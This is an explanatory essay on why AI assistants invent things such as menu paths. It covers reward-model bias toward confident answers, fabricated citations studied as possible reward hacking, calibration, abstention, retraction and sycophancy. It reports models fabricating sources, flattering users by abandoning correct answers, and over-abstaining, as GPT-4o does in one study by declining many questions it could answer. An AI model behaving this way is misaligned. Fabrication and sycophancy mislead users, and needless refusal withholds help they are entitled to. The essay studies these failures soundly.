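Post-training also rewards replies that people prefer. Developers often automate this with a reward model, which learns from human raters' choices between pairs of replies and then scores the assistant's replies. If the reward model scores a confident guess above an admission of doubt, the assistant learns to sound sure.

Reward models do seem to have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The researchers compared plain answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When an answer was wrong, a good reward model should have scored the doubtful version higher, but all five scored the plain version higher. When the researchers added the phrase to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy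 at choosing right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%.

This pressure is separate from right-or-wrong grading, because the reward models' scores changed with the wording even when the answer stayed the same. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had already found that every reward model it tested favoured replies that stated high confidence. The five reward models in the newer study are openly available and fairly small, though one led a standard ranking of reward models. Companies may train their own differently.

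Recent evidence about the human raters is scarcer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a cautious, accurate one. It relies on earlier work and reports no new experiment. Reward models learn from human choices, so their bias probably partly reflects a human one, but they may also exaggerate it.

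*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) examines how post-training affects fake citations, which are similar to invented menu paths. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, saved before post-training and after its successive stages. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

Most of the rise in fabrication came early. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after the stage in which models imitate example replies, and about 17 times as high after the preference stage that followed. A further stage of reinforcement learning made no difference. If rewards for confidence were the main cause, more of the rise should have come in the later stages. The pretrained models also cited very little, so part of the increase came from models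 starting to give citations at all.

Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, fabrication did not rise most for questions whose real sources were obscure, where inventing a source would benefit a model most. Post-trained models fabricated 68.9% of the time when the prompt asked for citations, compared with 39.5% for a neutral prompt. A grader that scored only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed, rated the post-trained models' answers higher in 86% of pairs, largely because they contained more citations.

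These results are consistent with models learning to produce whatever looks well supported but also, as Naboulsi points out, with models following instructions. The study did not vary the reward to test which explanation was right. Someone who asks where to find a setting is asking for a path, so an assistant that has learned to supply what users request may produce one, even if it was never rewarded for false paths.

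### Is the incentive account complete, and would users accept the remedy?

Incentives are only part of the explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale* treats scoring, the limits of computation and training on human preferences as complementary causes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that models may judge a claim by whether it appeared in their training text, even when the prompt supplies the relevant information. It also describes the effect of human-feedback training on hallucination as still debated. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other causes, including poor models, false training text and unfamiliar questions, but their conclusion that hallucination is "an incentive problem" is stronger than their evidence. New scoring rules would remove one reason to guess, but they would not teach a model which of its menu paths are wrong.

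Others doubt companies would want the remedy. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, told Science, according to Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*. Xing expects users accustomed to confident answers to leave an assistant that often declines to give one. Velldal, another researcher, partly disagrees in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*. He thinks people want clear answers but not wrong ones, and that an assistant that refuses too often would not be useful either.

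GPT-5-mini's 63.2% abstention rate would be intolerable in an everyday assistant, but SimpleQA is hard for both models, which got only about one question in five right even when told to guess. Most questions about common settings should be easier, so an assistant that abstained only when unsure would do so much less often. Xing's objection is probably weaker for menu paths than for many other facts. Someone who follows a false menu path usually finds out within a minute or two, which leaves the company with an annoyed user anyway, whereas a reader may never discover that a birthday is wrong.

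## Does a model know what it knows, and does it say so?

An assistant can abstain selectively only if its model contains a signal that separates answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. Researchers have found several such signals that work to some extent on trivia, arithmetic and programming questions. Their experiments did not include menu paths, so applying the results to menus is an inference.

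### Asking the model for a probability

The simplest way to test whether a model knows what it knows is to ask it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions, then showed each model the question with its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability that the model gave to "(A)" P(True). The largest model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and nearly all the tests used models without post-training.

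For example, the question might be where to report a bug, and the proposed answer might be "Open Help, then Report a Problem". A P(True) of 0.35 would mean the model assigns this path a 35% chance of being right. Unlike the probability of the exact wording, this number isn't split among different ways of wording the same path.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models. But P(True) was reasonably calibrated only when the prompt included solved examples. Without them, it usually stayed close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code. Models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people, perhaps because a model tends to write what it already finds plausible.

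When the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and 20 solved examples did not help. "The app has no such function" is a similar kind of answer. Although these models are now four years old, the result suggests that a model may be able to rank several possible menu paths and still fail to reject them all.

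Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, before proposing an answer. The researchers called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they sampled 30 answers and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the model learned to predict about 0.67. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, but this ability carried over only partly to other tasks.

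The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. Each figure is the probability that a question from the first group had a higher P(IK) than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
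| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration was worse than these figures suggest. The version trained only on trivia gave low scores to almost every story-completion question, including those the model could answer. On the word problems, which neither version was trained on, the trivia-only version was underconfident and the more broadly trained version was overconfident. A developer who trained P(IK) on general questions would therefore have to check it on menu questions before relying on its scores.

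P(IK) also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A footnote in the paper gives the example of naming a composite number (one with divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four. If a model could guess the Help menu correctly 70% of the time from convention alone, a P(IK) of 0.7 would be accurate. That score might justify suggesting the Help menu, but it would not be evidence that the model knew the product.

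A model might also learn which questions are hard in general instead of which ones it can answer itself. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that were pretrained on different text. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. General difficulty would still be a useful signal for an assistant, since an obscure setting is probably obscure to most models.

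### What post-training does to the numbers

Post-training can distort a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with human feedback and found their probabilities very poorly calibrated. This did not surprise them, because such training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. The pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but post-training weakened the match.

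Some of this damage is easy to repair without retraining the model. A model computes a raw score for each option before it turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by the same number, known as the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme if that number is greater than 1. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 95% becomes about 76%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed calibration on three different tests.

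Newer models seem to need a stronger correction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study, fitted temperatures of 4.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.9 for Qwen 80B, 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 29.3 for DeepSeek 671B. In the two-option example, a temperature of 29.3 would reduce 95% confidence to about 53%. The researchers did not test the pretrained versions, so these numbers don't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training. The two papers also used different questions.

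Changing the temperature has little effect on how a model's answers rank by confidence. It can make the model's confidence match its accuracy on average, but it can't separate wrong menu paths from right ones if the model gives both the same confidence.

### When a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers at all. The researchers traced how features (patterns in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) affect one another and the reply.

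Researchers found that Claude declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active and pushes the model towards replying that it lacks the information. If the question is about something the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate the known-entity features strongly enough, so the model declines to name his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude fairly consistently replied that Batkin played chess.

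The same suppression can happen by mistake when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the user wants. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper he had not written. The known-entity features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. For a less well-known researcher, it had declined without intervention.

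A menu question could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a user asks where to find an obscure export option in PowerPoint. PowerPoint appears very often in the model's training data, so the name might suppress the "can't answer" features even if the path never appeared there. The model would then write the most plausible path. If the user asked the same question about a small accounting program with an unfamiliar name, those features might stay active and the model would decline to answer.

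If this is right, assistants could be especially misleading about rarely used settings in famous apps. They know less about small products, but they would also decline to answer questions about them more often. The Soundslice case doesn't fit this well, because ChatGPT confidently described a function that Soundslice, a fairly specialised website, didn't have. The site's name may have been familiar enough to trigger an answer, or the phrasing of the users' questions may have mattered more. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

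An earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, to look for features that were active for only one group.

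One feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to known entities, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to unknown ones, such as "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Both features responded this way across all four kinds of entity. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing its influence greatly reduced refusals. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

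The autoencoders were trained on pretrained Gemma, but the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to teach the model to abstain based on a kind of recognition it already has. This would explain why a model can learn to say it doesn't know without learning any new facts, and why the result can be crude. A model that knows two facts about an app may answer a question about a third, which it doesn't know, because it recognises the app. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the features may be specific to recalling facts and don't imply other forms of self-knowledge.

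### Asking the same question several times

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, which doesn't require access to its activations. The model is probably more confident if it gives the same answer every time than if its answer keeps changing. But counting each different sentence as a different answer would exaggerate the disagreement, since the same menu path can be worded in many ways.

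Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in Nature in 2024, solves this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The spread across the groups is:

H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of answers that fall in group g or, in a fuller version, the total probability the model gives to answers in that group. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more groups.

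Suppose an assistant answers the question about reporting a bug five times:

| Sample | Answer | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Open Help, then Report a Problem." | A |
| 2 | "Go to the Help menu and tap Report a Problem." | A |
| 3 | "Open Settings, then Send Feedback." | B |
| 4 | "You'll find Report a Problem under Help." | A |
| 5 | "Tap your account icon, then Contact Support." | C |

Group A has three of the five answers, and groups B and C have one each:

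H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

If every sentence counted as a separate answer, H would be ln 5, or about 1.61. Grouping them shows that the model favours one path but often gives another. A developer could set a limit on H and have the assistant abstain or look up the answer when H exceeds it.

If all five answers had been "Open Help, then Report a Problem", H would be zero even though the app has no such item. Semantic entropy measures only whether the answers agree, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Such errors seem likely for menus, because the same conventions make a false path plausible each time. Repeated inventions do occur. Different models invented many of the same package names, and OpenAI's support bot recommended the same nonexistent menu item more than once.

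Farquhar and colleagues did not intend their method to catch a false menu path that a model repeats consistently. They use "confabulation" only for false answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms about menu paths. Notepad's font setting, for example, has two correct routes. An assistant that gave each route about half the time would have a fairly high semantic entropy, even though every answer was right. A developer could reduce this problem by grouping paths by the setting they reach, but that would require a map of the product's menus, and an assistant with that map could look up the path.

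### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A model doesn't necessarily use a signal that researchers can measure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four phases. It used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differed so much, and gave each four possible answers.

In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers recorded its probability for that answer and corrected it with the temperature method. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This gave them two measures of confidence before abstention was an option.

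In the second phase, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option. The prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. The model's probability-based confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would abstain on. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question wording or the ease of finding relevant Wikipedia text.

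The table compares the four models. The last two columns give the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Abstained | Confidence at which it abstained half the time | Probability-based confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
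| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

(The paper also gives a figure of 0.90 for GPT-4o's probability-based confidence, apparently from a separate set of questions used to fit the temperature.)

GPT-4o was not very selective when it abstained according to its confidence. In the first phase it gave 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones. Once it could abstain, it gave 300 right and 134 wrong, so it lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lost about 361 right answers and avoided about 205 wrong ones. An assistant that behaved like this with menu paths would withhold many useful answers. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and the cautious prompt probably made it abstain more often.

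The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention in Gemma, whose activations the researchers could change. They compared the model's activations on 25 questions where it clearly favoured an answer over abstaining with those on 25 where it did so only narrowly. They then added the difference to, or subtracted it from, the activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any change, 66.5% when the researchers pushed the activations furthest towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them furthest towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence end to 53.7% at the high-confidence end.

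This is good evidence that an internal state controls abstention, but it is less clear that the state is purely confidence. The researchers chose the contrasting questions by comparing Gemma's best answer with the abstention option, so their intervention may also have changed the model's general willingness to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the four answers. But the model picks the option with the highest probability, so that shift is nearly the same as the change in behaviour it is meant to explain.

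In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but most of them did not apply it accurately. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence, this gives about 46% for GPT-4o. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched at 80%, so GPT-4o was far too cautious. The figures were about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

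Gemma largely ignored the original instruction and followed the threshold only after the researchers tried 20 rephrasings. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that confidence guides abstention in models that do abstain than for the claim that models generally abstain when they should.

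The two measures of confidence were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), and each improved the prediction of abstention beyond what the other achieved alone. This was true of all four models, although stated confidence added very little for DeepSeek in the fourth phase. The researchers did not manipulate stated confidence, so this part of the evidence is predictive, not causal. It suggests that both measures partly reflect a richer internal state. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer contained information that helped predict abstention and that the two measures did not capture. What this information represents is still unknown.

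### Putting confidence into words

Users see only an assistant's words, so an internal signal helps them only if it affects what the assistant writes. Early researchers hoped that models could learn to express their uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues mention that Lin and colleagues, also in 2022, trained language models to state their confidence in arithmetic answers. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback could often state probabilities that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Asking for a number therefore seemed to avoid the damage from post-training. However, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models usually overstated their confidence when asked for it.

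The results for the four models in the abstention experiment look more like Xiong's. On average, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, compared with 3 to 11 points for temperature-corrected probabilities. Converting each confidence phrase into the accuracy that usually went with it reduced the error to about 3 points or less. But stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and converting the phrases can't change that.

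Stated confidence can be more informative on other questions. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), the same Gemma 3 27B model rated its answers to open trivia questions. It rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the abstention experiment. Its token probabilities did only slightly better on the trivia, at 75%. The difference between the experiments may come from SimpleQA's harder questions or from the four-option format. Either way, results on one set of questions are a poor guide to how well a model would rate its menu paths.

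Models may also state their confidence more accurately when they can reason first. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* cites a 2025 finding by Yoon and colleagues that even ordinary models stated better-calibrated confidence when prompted to think step by step. This matters because the abstention experiment allowed no written reasoning, while many current assistants reason before they reply.

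All these results depend on someone asking for a rating. Users rarely ask for one when they want to find a setting, so the assistant has to decide whether to write "I think". In 2024, Gal Yona and colleagues compared the hedges in models' answers with how much those answers disagreed when the same question was repeated. The models usually answered decisively, even when another attempt would have given a different answer. Asking for hedges produced more of them, but they did not match the disagreement well.

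In the five-sample menu example, an assistant whose words matched its internal confidence would sound less sure of "Open Settings, then Send Feedback" than of the Help path. Judging by Yona's results, a real assistant would probably sound equally sure of both.

### Is stated confidence only more generated text?

Some critics doubt that a model's stated confidence has anything to do with its chance of being right. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) write that when someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". They argue that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. On this view, it writes "I'm fairly sure" because the phrase suits the conversation. They add that a model trained to continue text doesn't naturally decline to continue it. All three are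 affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for a different kind of model, trained directly on quantitative records. It reports no new experiment on stated confidence.

The argument is reasonable for pretraining but less convincing for finished assistants, since Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default. A stronger test is to change a model's internal state without changing the text. If stated confidence depended only on the words in the conversation, this change would not affect it.

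Kumaran and colleagues ran this test, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and some of them also worked on the abstention experiment. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model's activations at each position can depend only on the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

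The researchers copied these activations from a question where Gemma had reported low confidence into one where it had reported high confidence. Its confidence rating for the second question fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Copying between two questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the change was not just a result of disrupting the model.

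The researchers also tested where the information behind the rating comes from. Using a short version of the prompt, they blocked the position that produces the rating from reading the line break, and about 21% of the ratings changed. Blocking it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer as soon as it has written it, store the result and retrieve it when asked for a rating. Most ratings stayed the same even when the line break was blocked, so there are probably other routes too, and the researchers describe this one as dominant but not exclusive.

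The stored evaluation contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in most of their tests of Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

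These results rule out the strongest form of the objection, since the ratings depend on an internal evaluation of the answer, but they do not show that the evaluation is accurate. The sceptics are still right that stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness, especially on hard questions. The model may have learned from human text what a good answer looks like, and it might rate answers by how plausible they seem. If so, it would give a conventional but false menu path a high rating for the same reason that it wrote the path.

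The trivia experiment also illustrates how a model can have a signal of uncertainty without expressing it. None of Gemma's answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", although the model, when asked, rated its confidence in many of them as low. The answers were only a few tokens long, which left little room for hedges, but a reader still could not have told the low-confidence answers from the others.

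A model can recognise an app's name before it answers, but it seems to evaluate a specific answer only after writing it. Changing Gemma's activations just before the answer had no effect on its later rating. An assistant that begins with "I'm not sure, but" may therefore be reacting to the question or the product's name rather than to the menu path it is about to give. It might judge the path better if it drafted the path before deciding whether to add a warning. A model that reasons before replying can do this without showing the user the draft, but these experiments didn't test whether drafting first makes warnings about menu paths more accurate.

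## Why does the assistant take its answer back when the user objects?

An assistant can take back a menu path unprompted, right after writing it, or only once the user says the item isn't there. The model's own evaluation of its answer matters in both cases, but after an objection theTAKEBACK also depends on what the user said and how readily the model gives way. Researchers have studied both cases with general questions, so applying their results to menu paths is an inference.

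### Retraction without an objection

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract errors they can recognise. They used questions that often produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and "Name a child of Joe Jackson". If a model named Hillary Clinton, the researchers asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted the question's requirements, for instance by giving her birthplace as Chicago. They then put the question and the wrong answer back into a conversation, as though the model had just written it, and let the model continue without any user objecting or asking for a check.

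Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted. Precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Kind of question | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Profession and birthplace | 26% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Child of a given parent | 15% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Profession and birthplace | 11% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Child of a given parent | 3% | 97% |
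| OLMo 2 7B | Profession and birthplace | 13% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Child of a given parent | 1.5% | 88% |

Even in the best result, the model did not retract about three in four of its wrong answers, although it could recognise every one of these errors when asked separately. Precision was mostly near 90%, but some of those figures mean little. OLMo's 88% comes from only 17 retractions, in a test where 83% of the answers were wrong, so retracting answers at random would have scored nearly as well.

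Recall also depended heavily on the question's wording. Llama's recall rose from 26% to 46% when the question began with "Can you name" and fell to 6% when it ended with "Just name one". The larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 53%. Yang and Jia excluded reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves with remarks such as "Wait, no", so assistants that reason before they reply may catch more of their errors than these small models did.

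To find out why the models retracted so little, Yang and Jia trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on right and wrong answers to other general questions. They then applied the probes to the activations just after each answer. The probes were poor at telling which answers were right but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that a model treats its wrong answer as true while writing it, even when it has the knowledge to contradict that answer. Ordinary uncertainty did not explain the retractions, since neither Llama's token probabilities nor the agreement among its repeated answers predicted them much better than chance.

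The researchers then changed the models' activations at the end of the answer. When they shifted the activations in the direction typical of wrong answers, the models retracted more than 70% of the time. Shifting them the other way cut retraction to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the internal state causes retraction, but the intervention did not make the models better at separating wrong answers from right ones. Llama retracted 93% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and roughly 87% of its right ones, so precision, the share of retracted answers that were wrong, fell to 52%.

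Some errors went uncorrected because the model stopped writing. Llama ended its reply right after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, recall rose from 26% to 57%, with precision at 83%. Continuing gives the model a chance to state a birthplace that conflicts with the question. But the added word made no difference on the questions about celebrities' parents. An assistant that had to describe a menu item after naming it might detect a conflict in the same way, or it might invent the description too.

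### Why models defend their own answers

A model may also defend an error that it could recognise. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models usually justified a wrong answer with further false claims, which they identified as false when asked separately. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time, so any working came afterwards and had to fit that answer.

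Those models are old, but newer ones also seem to treat their own statements more leniently than statements from other sources. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same false claim under different labels. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the label attributed it to an outside source, such as a user's message, than when the label attributed it to the model's own thoughts. The increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 settings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

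Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that the same models showed both this attachment to earlier answers and a tendency to withdraw them when criticized. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then told another model's supposed answer and accuracy. The researchers had invented the other model, which let them vary its advice freely. In half of the conditions, Gemma could not see its own first answer.

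When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time if it was shown. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence when the advice contained no information.

The researchers compared these changes in confidence with those of an ideal observer, who would adjust only as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. When Gemma could not see its own answer, its confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. When it could see its answer, its confidence still moved 2.0 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, after the researchers corrected for the boost from seeing the answer.

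An ordinary chat resembles the condition with the answer visible, since the assistant's earlier reply stays in the conversation. In that condition, the two biases largely cancelled out, and Gemma's final confidence was about 9 percentage points too high on average. The experiment therefore doesn't imply that assistants give in too easily overall. Also, the advice came from a supposed fellow model, and a user's complaint may have a different effect.

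### Challenging right answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it across production assistants and traced it partly to human raters who prefer agreement, so the training that rewards confident answers may also reward withdrawing them. Laban and colleagues showed in *Are You Sure?* (2023) that a simple challenge made models change their answers and become less accurate. Models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong. The most damaging wording of the challenge reduced accuracy almost three times as much as the least damaging.

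Newer models differ greatly in how easily they take back an answer. The table shows how four of them responded to "You are wrong!" in *Certainty robustness* (2026).

| Model | Right answers before the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 (71%) | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 (23%) | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 14 (19%) | 18 |
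| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 (8%) | 11 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 began with almost the same number of right answers, but Claude abandoned three times as many. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models with counterarguments and also found that models of similar accuracy differed substantially in how often they abandoned right answers. An assistant's general ability is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to a complaint about a menu path.

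Whether an assistant gives way may depend even more on the question than on the model. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed eight current models towards a wrong answer three times in a row, with reasoning switched off. The models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles.

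Most of these concessions came when the model could not solve the puzzle. Models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could solve reliably. When the researchers let two of the models reason as long as possible, both solved nearly all the hard puzzles and no longer gave way on any of them.

A path to a common setting is probably more like a well-established fact, and a path to a rare one more like a puzzle the model can't solve. But longer reasoning would probably help less with menus than with logic puzzles, because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a model can't work out by reasoning where the export option is in an unfamiliar product. Yang and colleagues also tested questions about quantities that nobody has measured, which reasoning cannot answer either. On those questions, two models never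 accepted the user's figure, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted it in 35.6% of conversations.

In these conversations the user always proposed a specific alternative, but someone who can't find a menu item usually has none to offer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested ten models on moral judgements and compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the answer. How the models ranked on giving way to one kind of objection was almost unrelated to how they ranked on the other, so a model that resists a user's wrong answer may still give way to "that's not right".

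Huang and Zhang also found that very different behaviour can lead to a changed answer. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated after an objection. It showed numerical work in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of six polite objections, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

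The limit on how much a model can write before answering again can determine which of these behaviours a user gets. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied that limit.

| Qwen3 4B, general-knowledge questions | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
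| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

When the model had enough room to reason, the objection corrected more answers than it spoiled. The effect depends on the model's initial accuracy, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to lose. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, an objection raises its accuracy only when its initial accuracy is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3 4B with long replies, this threshold is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so the objection raised it.

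Making a model less likely to change its answers can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When Lee changed the activations of Qwen3 4B to stop it abandoning right answers, it no longer abandoned any, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning, so the trade-off may be less severe when it can reason first.

### When is giving way reasonable?

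A user who says "It isn't there" is giving evidence about the menu, so the assistant would be wrong to ignore it. How much the objection should lower the assistant's confidence depends on how confident it was before and on how often users overlook menu items that exist.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the item exists in the user's version, and users miss a real item 20% of the time. If the item doesn't exist, they always report that it is missing. Bayes' rule then gives:

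P(exists, given "it isn't there") = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.14/0.44 ≈ 0.32

The path is now more likely to be wrong than right, so the assistant should retract it. The result is different if the assistant started with a well-founded 98%:

P(exists, given "it isn't there") = (0.98 × 0.2) / (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.196/0.216 ≈ 0.91

If the assistant retracted its answer here, it would be withdrawing a correct path about nine times in ten. Asking which version or device the user has would be better, since the answer may explain the missing item or give the user a reason to look again. If an assistant reacted twice as strongly as it should, as Gemma did to opposing advice, its confidence in the path would drop to about 83% instead of 91%.

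The 20% is an assumption. If half of all users overlooked a badly hidden button, the same objection would lower the probability from 70% to only about 54%. A specific objection should also count for more than a vague one, because a user who lists everything in the Help menu has probably not overlooked an item there, whereas "that's wrong" may come from someone who hasn't opened the menu.

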